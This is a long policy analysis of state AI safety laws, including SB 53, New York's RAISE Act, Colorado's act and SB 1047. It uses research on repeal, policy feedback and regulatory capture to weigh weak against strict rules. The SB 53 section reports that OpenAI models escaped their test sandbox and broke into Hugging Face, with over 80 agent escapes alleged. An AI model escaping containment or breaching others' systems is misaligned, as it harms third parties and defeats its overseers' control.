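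Illinois built on SB 53, which is some evidence that the California law was a good first step. Illinois's 2026 law requires the annual outside audits that California dropped, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. Companies that had already written frameworks for California would have found it easier to accept audits of them, though the two companies' support doesn't prove that this was their reason.

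Illinois built on SB 53, but New York's governor used it as a model for weakening a stricter bill. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments dropped the ban, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and replaced much of the text with language from SB 53, but kept New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports.

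Colorado's 2024 AI act shows how a more demanding law can be delayed before it takes effect. The act dealt with discrimination, not catastrophic risk. It required companies that developed or used AI for decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters to take reasonable care to prevent unfair treatment, and it generally required those using AI to assess its effects and let people appeal decisions. Governor Jared Polis signed it reluctantly and asked legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They could not agree on how, so in August 2025 they postponed it until June 30, 2026.

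According to Simpson, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law on April 9, 2026, in *xAI v. Bonta*. The following month, before companies had to comply with the law, Colorado replaced it with a narrower one that drops the general duty of care and relies more on notices, explanations and human review. The new law is due to take effect in January 2027.

A modest law can also end up in court. xAI sued over California's AB 2013, which only requires developers to publish general summaries of their training data. But Sokhansanj, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries and did not sue. A light requirement may still draw opposition, but it can leave the opponents with fewer allies.

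### When the weaker rule prevents more harm

Suppose a weak rule prevents 10 units of harm each year it is in force, and there is a 5 percent chance each year that legislators repeal or gut it. A strict rule prevents 30 units a year, but the yearly chance that legislators repeal or gut it is 25 percent. These numbers are invented, since AI safety laws are too new for anyone to have measured how quickly they fail.

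If a rule's hazard h, its yearly risk of ending, is constant, the rule lasts 1 ÷ h years on average, which is 20 years for the weak rule and four for the strict one. With no time limit, the weak rule is therefore expected to prevent 10 × 20 = 200 units of harm, and the strict one 30 × 4 = 120. Over T years, the expected total is (a ÷ h) × (1 − e^(−hT)), where a is the harm prevented per year and the risk is assumed to run continuously through the year.

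| Period | Weak rule prevents | Strict rule prevents | Chance of passing that the strict rule needs, if the weak one is certain to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 28 | 63 | 44% |
| 10 years | 79 | 110 | 71% |
| 18 years | 119 | 119 | About 100% |
| Unlimited | 200 | 120 | Cannot match it |

The weak rule takes 18 years to catch up with the strict one. This is a serious problem for the case for modest rules, because many people who worry about advanced AI expect the greatest danger well before then. If the danger is a single catastrophe, the relevant measure is how much protection is likely to remain when it comes. By that measure, the strict rule is better for the first five and a half years, and the weak rule is better after that.

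The chance of enactment can change which rule is better, even over a short period. If the strict rule has a 30 percent chance of passing and the weak one 90 percent, their expected totals over three years are 19 and 25. Supporters of SB 53 can reasonably say they faced this situation, since Newsom had already vetoed the stricter bill. But a failed bill may still achieve something. After the veto, Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) to set out principles for regulation, and SB 53 followed from it.

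Tightening the weak rule later also makes a large difference. If legislators doubled its effect after five years without making repeal more likely, it would prevent about 113 units over ten years, slightly more than the strict rule. Keeping repeal from becoming more likely is the hard part, because the early rule must have reduced opposition or created defenders by then, as California's electricity standard did. If the repeal hazard rose to 25 percent when the rule was tightened, the rule would be nearly as fragile as one that started strict.

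### SB 53 in its first year

The law took effect on January 1, 2026. Within weeks, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI denied the accusation (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim*, 2026). The dispute shows one way the law can work, because outsiders could point to a legal duty to keep a published promise. But they could not sue to enforce that duty, and the attorney general does not appear to have brought a case.

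SB 53 faced a harder test in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The law did not require OpenAI to report this to the state. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Property damage counts as catastrophic only above $1 billion. The Assembly committee's list of concessions includes limiting some kinds of reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm, so the sponsors may have bargained away the information that mattered most in the law's first year.

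Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong. By September, he was saying that Newsom should have accepted the original draft (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

The state eventually acted against OpenAI, but it mainly used older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). His office was also monitoring whether the wider industry complied with California law. On November 16 Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 for each unfair practice (Xinhua, *California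 sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases of agents escaping its control during tests, but had made only 27 of them public. If that is right, it weakens the case for SB 53 as a source of evidence, because the public learned about these incidents from Hugging Face, OpenAI's own statements and the attorney general's civil investigation. But the emergency services office may have received other reports in confidence, and its first annual summary is not due until January.

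### How a weak rule can do harm

A weak first rule may also keep stricter ones from following. Bommasani and colleagues urge care in early design choices because these can shape policy for a long time. Critics of SB 53 can use the same argument against it. Once a state has an AI safety law, legislators can tell voters that they have dealt with the problem, and developers can oppose anything stricter as a burden on companies that already comply. New York's amendments suggest that this risk is real. The next test will be whether California closes the reporting gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed.

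Some weak rules can make products less safe even if nobody uses them as an excuse. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies that work on a product in turn. A generalist builds an AI model and makes it safe to some degree. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening, and can make it safer. They share the revenue, which rises in proportion to the product's final safety. Each company pays for its own improvements, and the cost rises with the square of the improvement, so sharing the work is cheaper than leaving it all to one company. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company, and a company that doesn't meet its minimum must leave the market.

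In the simplest case, the companies have equal costs and split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 units of safety and the product reaches 0.5. If the regulator requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.49, the generalist can stop spending on safety, because the specialist will add all 0.49 units itself to stay in business. The product's safety then falls to 0.49. The generalist's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, while the specialist's falls from 0.1875 to about 0.005.

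With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe. A lower minimum changes nothing, because the generalist earns more by carrying on as before. A somewhat higher one makes the product safer. Regulating both companies works best. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than it did without regulation. Both had wanted to invest more, but neither could rely on the other to do the same.

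The model assumes that customers can recognize safety and will pay for it, that companies always obey the rules, and that nobody lobbies to change them. It also leaves out harm to people who aren't customers. It predicts that rules can backfire when they bind only the companies adapting AI for particular uses, an approach that some opponents of SB 1047 preferred. SB 53 puts its duties on the companies that build general-purpose AI, so the model does not predict that SB 53 will backfire.

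Anthropic made an argument close to the model's more hopeful result in its letter supporting SB 53. It wrote that without a common legal requirement, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. But SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety. Each developer writes its own framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels, KQED reported in July.

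## The case against relying on constituencies

A weak first law can lead to a stronger one only if it wins defenders or reduces opposition in the meantime. Some political scientists doubt that policies do this often enough to plan on it. Other critics, mostly economists and technology investors, expect defenders to appear but think they will protect their own income, whether or not the policy works.

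### Why most policies win few defenders

Galvin and Thurston argue in *The Limits of Policy Feedback as a Party-Building Tool* that policies do not "always, or even very often" create their own political support. They mainly criticize politicians who expect a popular program to win votes for their party, but much of the argument also applies to whether the program survives. Many people don't know which benefits they receive or who provided them. Those who do know tend to judge a policy by their party loyalty, which the policy rarely changes.

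A policy that prevents losses can struggle to win supporters because people may not notice what it prevented. Much of the $787 billion stimulus of 2009 went to preventing losses such as cuts to state services and public jobs. A year later, almost two-thirds of people in a Pew survey did not believe it had created jobs. AI safeguards have the same problem in a more extreme form. A teacher whose job the stimulus saved might at least have heard that layoffs were coming, but nobody hears about an engineered pandemic that a safety test prevented.

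Support from both parties does not solve this. The No Child Left Behind Act, which required states to test pupils and penalized schools with poor results, passed with large majorities from both parties. Béland, Rocco and Waddan (2019) write in *Policy Feedback and the Politics of the Affordable Care Act* that the law never won over educators or the state officials who had to enforce it, and that Congress effectively replaced it in 2015. The law is a closer parallel to AI testing rules than a pension program is.

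Galvin and Thurston think a policy's survival depends more on whether its supporters keep winning elections than on the constituency it creates. But they accept that some policies do well without public attention. The tax deduction for charitable gifts dates from 1917, and charities defend it even though most voters rarely think about it. So Galvin and Thurston's argument is much stronger against relying on mass support than against relying on organized defenders.

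### Public opinion and the Affordable Care Act

More than any other recent American law, the Affordable Care Act should have built a mass constituency. By 2016, about 20 million fewer people lacked health insurance than in 2010. The law also needed defenders, since it faced more than 2,000 legal challenges and over 70 repeal attempts in Congress in its first decade, according to Scheffler (2024).

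The Affordable Care Act's effect on public opinion was small. In May 2010, 41 percent of people in the Kaiser Family Foundation's poll viewed the act favorably and 44 percent unfavorably. In October 2016, almost three years after the main benefits began, 45 percent held each view. The Supreme Court had let states decide whether to expand Medicaid, so researchers could compare states that did with states that did not. *Policy Effects, Partisanship, and Elections*, by Sances and Clinton, used nearly 300,000 survey responses to estimate that expansion made people 1.5 percentage points more positive about the act and 2.2 points less likely to support repeal. These averages include many people who gained nothing directly, and the effect was strongest among those most likely to benefit.

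Medicaid expansion's effect on voter turnout faded. Clinton and Sances (2018), in *The Politics of Policy*, compared counties in neighboring states that had made different choices about expanding the program. Where many people were eligible, expansion raised turnout by up to three percentage points in 2014, but the difference had disappeared by 2016. Voter registration rose by three to four points and stayed higher, perhaps because agencies that enroll people in Medicaid must also offer to register them to vote.

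Campbell (2020) suggests in *The Affordable Care Act and Mass Policy Feedbacks* that the law's design made organizing difficult. Some people got Medicaid, some bought subsidized private insurance and others stayed on their parents' plans, so they could not easily recognize each other as beneficiaries of the same law. The beneficiaries of an AI safeguard would be even harder to organize, because they include everyone. But Campbell warns that researchers may have looked for feedback effects too early. People can take years to see a program as part of their interests, and voting is a poor measure of how much they value it.

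The best evidence against the skeptics is the attempt to repeal the Affordable Care Act, which shows that mass support can stay hidden until somebody threatens the policy. *Policy Threat, Partisanship, and the Case of the Affordable Care Act* (Mettler, Jacobs and Zhu, 2023) reports five surveys of a panel of Americans between 2010 and 2018. Support rose once Republicans had the power to repeal the law, including among people on low incomes and people who had not previously noticed the law affecting them. In June 2017, favorable opinion in the Kaiser poll passed 50 percent for the first time.

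A threat of repeal seems less likely to overcome party loyalty when the policy is an AI testing rule. Mettler and colleagues expected a threat to have this effect when a policy met basic needs, as medical care clearly does. Repealing a testing rule would not take away anything people were using. A recent accident might help them imagine what they could lose, but then the accident would account for much of the effect.

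### Who opposed repeal in 2017

Organized groups reacted to the repeal bill before most of the public did. RealClearHealth's *100 Days of Health Care* (2017) describes governors objecting first, followed by hospitals and patient groups, and then the public. For *Healthcare Reform Repeal Efforts in the United States in 2017*, Hoornbeek, Lanese and colleagues (2018) collected 95 letters, press releases and other documents from seven health, insurance and business groups. Three hospital and doctor groups produced 58 of them.

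These groups had a lot to lose from repeal. A study commissioned by two hospital associations had estimated that hospitals would lose at least $165 billion. Insurers had gained subsidized customers. Sixteen states with Republican governors had expanded Medicaid, and their budgets now depended on federal money. Governors may also have influenced voters. *The Affordable Care Act and Polarization in the United States* (Pacheco, Haselswerdt and Michener, 2020) found that opinion of the act was less polarized in states where a Republican governor supported the expansion.

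It is much less clear that the defenders changed votes in the Senate. Béland and colleagues analyzed how Republican senators voted on three repeal bills that July:

| Bill | Did coming from a state that had expanded Medicaid make a Republican less likely to vote for it? |
|---|---|
| Broad repeal with a replacement | No clear effect, though leaders had promised extra money to two senators from such states |
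| Repeal of the act's main coverage provisions, including the Medicaid expansion | Probably, but the evidence is weak with only 52 senators |
| "Skinny" repeal, which left the expansion alone | No clear effect; ideology predicted every vote except John McCain's |

McCain's vote defeated the last repeal bill, and he mostly objected to how his party had written it. Béland and colleagues conclude that policy feedback was only part of the reason repeal failed.

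Hospitals, doctors and insurers all wanted to keep the Affordable Care Act's tax penalty for going without insurance, an important provision that pushed healthy people to buy coverage. But the penalty was the least popular part of the act, and Congress eliminated it in a tax bill in December 2017. Legislators could remove an AI testing rule in the same way, and few voters would notice.

Organized defenders still look more effective than mass ones on this record. The organized groups noticed the threat early, knew which provisions they needed and had staff to respond. But the American Hospital Association alone has about 5,000 member hospitals and other providers, so most members of Congress have some in their districts. AI auditors and specialist insurers have no comparable presence. Hospitals were also defending a law that brought them paying customers, whereas an AI safety law mostly imposes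 costs on the industry it regulates.

### Defenders who protect their income

The second group of skeptics would find the hospitals' campaign worrying even if it had saved the whole act. Hospital and doctor groups defended the parts that brought in paying patients but took no strong position on the rule that larger employers must offer insurance. The US Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the act, joined them in defending payments to insurers. Similarly, even honest AI auditors who are independent of the developers might fight for annual audits that rarely find anything while ignoring an incident-reporting rule that would do more for safety.

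Economists call the general problem regulatory capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues define it in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. In the classic version, which George Stigler described in 1971, established companies seek strict rules to keep competitors out. Later writers also include cases where companies get rules weakened or left unenforced.

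Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained how such rules can attract sincere supporters too. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted the same ban because it sent them customers. Politicians could please both while talking only about morality. The R Street Institute points out that these "bootleggers and Baptists" alliances need not be cynical. Supporters of AI safeguards who recruit auditors and insurers are deliberately building such an alliance.

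### Who makes this charge about AI rules

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied Yandle's phrase to AI in a July 2023 interview reported by Fortune (2023). He called people who fear disaster the Baptists and the heads of large AI companies the bootleggers. A month earlier, he had warned that those companies wanted a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors," which Fortune reported in a story about a similar warning from another investor, Bill Gurley. Andreessen's co-founder, Ben Horowitz, told Axios in *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024) that parts of Executive Order 14110 were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture." The libertarian magazine Reason has made the same criticism of the European Union's AI Office, which works with developers and citizen groups on AI rules.

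Open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and modify, have also raised the issue. They include Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

Critics' main evidence is that leading developers have asked for regulation. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed licenses for powerful models in Senate testimony in May 2023. He said OpenAI did not want to slow down startups or open-source work, but that they would still have to "comply with things." Critics add that compliance is harder for a small company than a large one. An op-ed that Andreessen Horowitz republished on its website concludes that the real purpose of AI regulation is to suppress open-source innovation and deter startups.

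The argument works well against a license that every developer would need. It is weaker against Executive Order 14110, which required reports but no license, and against laws such as California's SB 53 that spare small companies most duties. However, an exempt startup may build its product on a large company's open model. Ramaswamy and Perault, who also write for Andreessen Horowitz, predict in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (2026) that startups and researchers will base their AI development on open-source tools. A rule that discouraged large companies from publishing models could therefore hurt startups it did not cover.

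Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. Most of the experts said they feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted it was a significant problem at the time. One said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. The sample was small and excluded people who worked for developers, and the interviews predate most of the current laws.

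A former congressional staffer in the same study described a more plausible kind of capture. Large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so they avoid new costs while competitors have to catch up. SB 53 comes close to this because it lets each developer write its own safety framework. Auditors and compliance staff could then become attached to a rule that changed very little.

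Those who allege capture have interests of their own. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI startups, and Hugging Face hosts open models. Because of such interests, Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate complaints about capture, though an investor with money at stake can still be right that a rule is bad.

### Rules that resist correction

A constituency that makes a good rule hard to repeal can do the same for a bad one. Even if voters elect a government that wants to change the policy, a small, well-funded group may be able to block the change. This matters particularly for AI because a threshold based on computing power could soon cover harmless models or miss dangerous ones.

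American ethanol policy shows how a constituency can keep defending a policy after its benefits come into doubt. In 2005 Congress required fuel companies to use biofuels, and in 2007 it greatly increased the required amounts, with support from farmers and some environmentalists. Researchers now dispute whether corn ethanol reduces emissions at all, but corn growers and ethanol producers still defend the mandate.

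Supporters of constituency-building can reply that a constituency makes a rule harder to repeal, but not impossible. Illinois legislators reduced the damages available under their biometric privacy law even though lawyers profited from it. Supporters can also design the rule so that it is easier to correct.

A sunset date would end the law unless legislators renewed it, so its defenders would have to justify it regularly. But opponents could end a useful law by doing nothing. In September 2025, a federal law protecting companies that shared information about cyberattacks expired, even though business groups and members of both parties wanted to keep it. Congress temporarily revived it that November. It may be safer to let only the technical thresholds expire, or to require a review while the law stays in force.

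Published data would help outsiders judge whether the defenders' work is useful. A regulator could report how many serious problems auditors found, how many of them were fixed, and which later incidents came from problems the audits had missed. Some details would have to stay secret, since describing an unfixed weakness could help an attacker.

Legislators could also create defenders whose interests conflict. An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to complain about useless audits, and trial lawyers have a reason to oppose legal immunity that auditors want. But these groups could agree to protect each other's provisions.

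| Skeptical claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI safeguards rarely win defenders | Legislators repeal an audit requirement and only existing safety groups object | Auditors or insurers spend heavily to defend a rule they had not campaigned for |
| Paid defenders protect their income more than safety | Auditors oppose a cheaper test that works at least as well | Auditors support a better rule that reduces their fees |
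| Durable rules resist correction | Legislators keep a threshold that their own experts consider obsolete because paid defenders object | Legislators update the threshold and keep the rest of the law |

The Illinois audit requirement could provide some of the first evidence. It will cover so few companies that comparing their accident rates with other developers' may reveal little for years, but researchers should be able to see much sooner which amendments the auditors support and which they oppose.

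## Whether putting a rule into statute is enough

If AI safeguards have trouble winning defenders, their supporters could rely on the slowness of Congress. Repealing a federal statute takes a House majority, usually 60 Senate votes, and the president's signature. Many laws stay in force because nobody gets around to repealing them, and an AI testing rule might last the same way. Researchers who have followed programs, laws and ballot measures over long periods disagree about how much these last because of inertia and how much because people defend them.

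### How often federal programs end

In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked 2,059 federal domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003 and recorded when each one ended, merged with another or changed form. According to political scientist Eric Patashnik's 2021 summary for the Niskanen Center, a program had a 4 to 5 percent chance of changing or ending in each of its first ten years, including a 1 percent chance of ending outright. About 15 percent of programs had ended within 20 years. Those that survived the first decade were much more likely to continue unchanged.

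At those rates, between a third and two-fifths of programs change or end within ten years. That is close to the 5 percent yearly risk assumed for a weak rule in the earlier example, although a merger does not necessarily weaken a program. The risk was higher when the parties' strength in Congress had changed substantially since the program passed.

The falling risk may mean that programs gain defenders as they age, but it could also appear if no program ever became safer. Suppose half of all programs face an 8 percent risk every year and the other half face 1 percent. The average risk among the surviving programs starts at 4.5 percent and falls to about 3.3 percent after ten years and 2.3 percent after 20, because the fragile programs tend to end sooner.

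The data also come from a catalog of federal assistance, such as grants and loans. Nearly every program listed had recipients who would notice if it ended, but an AI testing rule might have none.

### When Congress repeals major laws

In *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) counted 89 major repeals from 1877 to 2012, or about 1.3 per two-year Congress. They found the repeals in old newspapers and reference books, then used survival analysis to estimate what made a repeal more likely.

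Partisan factors had the largest effects on repeal. Repeals were most common when the majority was united and had recently returned to power after a long time in the minority, with a backlog of laws it wanted to undo. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation* cites 1995, when Republicans took control of both chambers for the first time in decades. The model predicts that a one-standard-deviation increase in their unity would have roughly tripled the probability of repeal (a 208 percent increase). Greater unity made no difference for a party that had controlled both chambers for the previous ten years. Tax laws and laws passed to fight a war also had a higher risk of repeal in the model.

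An earlier study by Ragusa, described in LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”*, tracked landmark laws from 1951 to 2006. The risk of repeal rose for about ten years after a law passed and then fell. The risk could have fallen because the fragile laws had already been repealed, but that doesn't explain the earlier rise, which probably reflects the time opponents need to win elections. Divided government lowered the risk by about 25 percent.

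That study counted a law as repealed once Congress had removed any of its provisions. By this measure, Congress repealed the Affordable Care Act in April 2011, when it dropped an obscure tax-reporting requirement. The measure suits a study of how often Congress reopens old decisions, but it is a poor guide to whether a law still works.

Even a law that a major party has promised to repeal can last. *Intensity, Geography, and Time* (Mayhew and Yan 2025) examines the three largest domestic repeal drives since 1900. Prohibition was in the Constitution, the hardest part of American law to change, yet it lasted only from 1919 to 1933. The Affordable Care Act survived its repeal drive in 2017. A clause of the 1947 Taft–Hartley Act that lets states ban contracts requiring workers to pay union fees has also survived, although the Democratic platform called nine times between 1948 and 1980 for repealing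 all or part of the act. The House voted to repeal the clause in 1965, but a Senate filibuster stopped the bill. Business groups had also lobbied hard to keep the clause, so it did not survive only because repeal is difficult to pass.

### The forecast for 2025

Republicans won control of Congress and the White House in 2024 after promising to undo several Democratic laws. In *Undoing Past Policies*, Ragusa predicted that they would find this surprisingly difficult. They were not a newly ascendant majority, having held both chambers as recently as 2018. Ragusa expected modest changes to the Affordable Care Act and gave two newer laws a good chance of surviving: the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes semiconductor factories, and the Inflation Reduction Act (IRA), which subsidized clean energy.

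The IRA's supporters hoped that its money would create a constituency in both parties. In *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy subsidies?*, Mihan and Fankhauser (2025) identified 32 House Republicans who might oppose full repeal, partly because of the money going to their districts. Eighteen had already signed a letter asking the Speaker not to repeal the energy credits prematurely.

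Congress passed its main tax and spending law in July 2025. The Congressional Research Service's two-part *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025) shows how unevenly the law treated the IRA's beneficiaries.

| Tax credit | Who had a direct stake | What the 2025 law did |
|---|---|---|
| Electric vehicles | Buyers, carmakers and businesses with fleets | Ended it for vehicles acquired after September 30, 2025 |
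| Home solar and energy efficiency | Homeowners and installers | Ended it after 2025 |
| New wind and solar plants | Developers | Required them to start construction before July 5, 2026, or produce power before 2028 |
| Parts for clean energy | Manufacturers | Cut its projected cost by about half |
| Existing nuclear plants | Their owners | Kept it, with limits on foreign ties |
| Carbon capture | Power and industrial companies | Kept it and raised the amount for reused carbon by about 40 percent |
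| Clean fuels | Fuel producers and farmers | Extended it by two years, through 2029 |

Having many beneficiaries did not protect a credit. More than 500,000 people claimed the credits for new and used electric cars in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service, but Congress ended both. Nuclear operators and fuel producers are far fewer, but they are organized and have long had Republican allies.

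Ragusa was right about CHIPS. The same law raised the investment credit for semiconductor factories from 25 to 35 percent, and the accounting firm EY lists the changes for that industry among the law's benefits to manufacturers. On health care, Congress kept the Medicaid expansion but added work requirements for many of the adults it covers. The Congressional Budget Office expected the law as a whole to leave about 10 million more people uninsured by 2034, which is hard to call modest. Ragusa's forecast for the IRA was mostly wrong, although Congress did not repeal the whole statute.

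The expected Republican resistance did not stop the bill. The Spokesman-Review reported that 17 of the 20 congressional districts due to receive the most investment from the credit for clean-energy parts had Republican representatives, and that all 17 representatives voted for the bill. It passed its final House vote 218 to 214 with two Republicans opposed, so two more could have defeated it.

One reason may be that the law spared many of the companies best placed to fight it. Wind and solar plants that began construction before 2025 could still claim the older credits, so projects that had not started bore much of the loss. Legislators could similarly let existing AI auditors finish their contracts while ending the requirement for new audits.

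Voters were also slow to connect the investments with the law. *Breaking Down or Charging Up*, a study of clean-energy factories, found that the IRA gave Democrats no electoral boost. In *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks*, DeSmith reports that local beneficiaries did not credit the federal lawmakers responsible. But *Green Subsidies and Local Transitions* (2026) found that support for renewable energy policy rose, especially among Republicans, in areas where the IRA's bonus credits increased investment. These results are compatible because people can come to like wind farms without rewarding the party that paid for them. The IRA was less than three years old when Congress cut it, and many of its factories had not opened.

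An AI safety statute would have one advantage over the IRA. Republicans cut back the IRA through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass tax and spending changes with a simple majority. Senate rules keep most regulation out of such bills, as the failed attempt to abolish the audit oversight board showed, so opponents of a testing requirement would usually need 60 votes to repeal it. A rule with no money attached may therefore be harder to repeal, even though fewer people would defend it.

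### Ballot measures that barely passed

A popular law is more likely both to pass and to survive, so comparing laws that lasted with laws that did not cannot easily show whether inertia or popularity kept them in place. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff addressed this problem with a regression discontinuity design, which compares proposals that narrowly passed with proposals that narrowly failed. A ballot measure that gets 50.5 percent of the vote has almost the same support as one that gets 49.5 percent, and bad weather or a late advertisement could have reversed either result. If the winners are much more likely to be in force decades later, passage itself probably made the difference.

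Freitas-Groff collected the histories of more than 800 state policies put to referendums since 1900 and decided by no more than 2.5 percentage points. According to a summary by Stanford IRiSS, a social science institute, policies that narrowly passed were 40 percentage points more likely to be in effect 20, 40 or 100 years later than those that narrowly failed.

After a century, almost 80 percent of the measures that narrowly passed were in force, compared with almost 40 percent of those that narrowly failed. The gap would have been 100 points on the day after the vote, so it had shrunk by about 60. Roughly 40 of those points came from failed measures that were adopted later, and only about 20 from passed measures that were no longer in force. Advocates of a failed policy often try again. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, used the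 same method on land conservation and found that municipalities where a measure narrowly failed went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums than those where one narrowly passed.

The best evidence that a law can last without defenders comes from Freitas-Groff, who found no sign that policies created their own support over time. The explanation that best fit the data was that a policy reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high, and people then move on. The pattern held across subjects and was no weaker for policies with large effects. Smaller samples of congressional legislation and foreign referendums gave similar results.

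But the average covers many kinds of policy, and two exceptions matter for AI. First, policies lasted less well when interest in them could be expected to grow after the vote, which is likely for AI as more people use it and more companies invest in it. Second, failed proposals in Congress often passed later in a weaker form. If a milder AI bill would have passed anyway, passing a strict one now may make less difference than the referendum figures suggest.

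State ballot measures can also have stronger legal protection than ordinary laws. In California, for example, legislators generally cannot amend a statute that voters passed by initiative unless the initiative allows it or voters approve the change. The design also does not directly measure the role of organized defenders. A measure that narrowly passed may have lasted because nobody challenged it, or because a trade association quietly stopped every challenge before it reached a vote.

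### Airlines and the tax code

Patashnik looked for such defenders by following individual reforms over many years. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), he argues that reforms last when they give people a stake in the new arrangement, lead companies to make investments they cannot easily reverse, and divide or weaken the old opponents. Airline deregulation did all three.

Until 1978 a federal board decided which airlines could fly each route and what they could charge. Congress phased out these controls and closed the board at the end of 1984. Airlines reorganized their routes around hub airports, new carriers competed on price, and several airlines that had grown up under regulation went bankrupt. By the time delays and bankruptcies led some critics to call for regulation to return, the surviving airlines had built their fleets and schedules around the new system, and the board no longer existed.

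The Tax Reform Act of 1986 also passed with support from both parties. It cut the top income tax rate from 50 to 28 percent and paid for this by closing many tax breaks. Few companies had to reorganize in ways that depended on the broader tax base. Lobbyists for the old breaks kept their clients, and the congressional committees that wrote tax law kept the power to grant new ones. Congress never repealed the act, but it undid much of what the act had achieved by raising the top rate to 31 percent in 1990 and 39.6 percent in 1993 and by adding new breaks. A presidential panel counted nearly 15,000 changes to the tax code by 2005.

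Inertia is weakest where legislators return to a subject every year, which would explain why the tax case seems to contradict Freitas-Groff's finding. Congress has to keep raising money, so lobbyists always have another tax bill to work on. AI policy has begun to look similar, with new bills on liability, chatbots and state laws in every session.

Airline deregulation is an encouraging example but an imperfect guide for AI. Lower fares also helped deregulation survive, so Patashnik's account cannot show how much the industry's investments contributed. More importantly, deregulation required officials to stop regulating, whereas a safeguard that depends on testing or reporting fails if officials don't keep working on it, which can happen without any change in the law.

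### Laws that stay on the books

Counting repeals misses this kind of failure. The Robinson–Patman Act of 1936, which limits suppliers' ability to charge competing stores different prices, is still in force. But the Federal Trade Commission went more than 20 years without bringing a case under it before suing a liquor distributor in December 2024. Ragusa notes that presidents can also change policy by cutting staff or rescinding regulations, and that Congress can undo a program by refusing to fund it. Berry and colleagues tracked programs' budgets as well as their survival, but even a well-funded office can choose not to enforce its rules.

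Enforcement of an AI law could fail even if the statute remained intact. If Congress required developers to report dangerous test results but the receiving office had two employees, the law could last for decades without preventing anything. Defenders outside government are most useful in such cases, because an auditor or insurer that relies on the reports would notice if they stopped coming.

Technology could also make an AI law obsolete faster than in most of the cases these researchers studied. Freitas-Groff found a larger persistence effect after excluding policies that had arguably become obsolete, but those policies had decades to do so. The 60-vote requirement that makes an AI law hard to repeal would also make an outdated computing threshold hard to replace, and if the law had no defenders, few people would press for a new threshold.

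## Whether California's SB 1047 organized opponents faster than defenders

Inertia protects a law only after it passes, and until then it helps opponents, who can stop a bill by persuading a single governor. Advocates of strict AI rules therefore have to ask whether a demanding bill will attract more opponents than supporters before it can take effect. SB 1047 is the best American case because California's legislature recorded who took each side.

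State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. For models that cost more than $100 million to train, the final version would have required safety plans, shutdown controls, yearly outside audits and testing before release. Developers would have had to test whether each model could cause a "critical harm," meaning mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage or something comparable, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to check their customers' identities.

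### From nine opponents to 159

The supporters organized first. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), which reproduces the legislature's records, lists 41 organizations in favor and nine against, all of them business or trade groups, at the bill's first hearing in April. The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 on May 21.

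By August 28 the official list had 43 supporters and 159 opponents. The supporters had gained only the Latino Community Foundation and the Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce, and the chamber also appeared among the opponents. Every organization on the April list was still on the same side.

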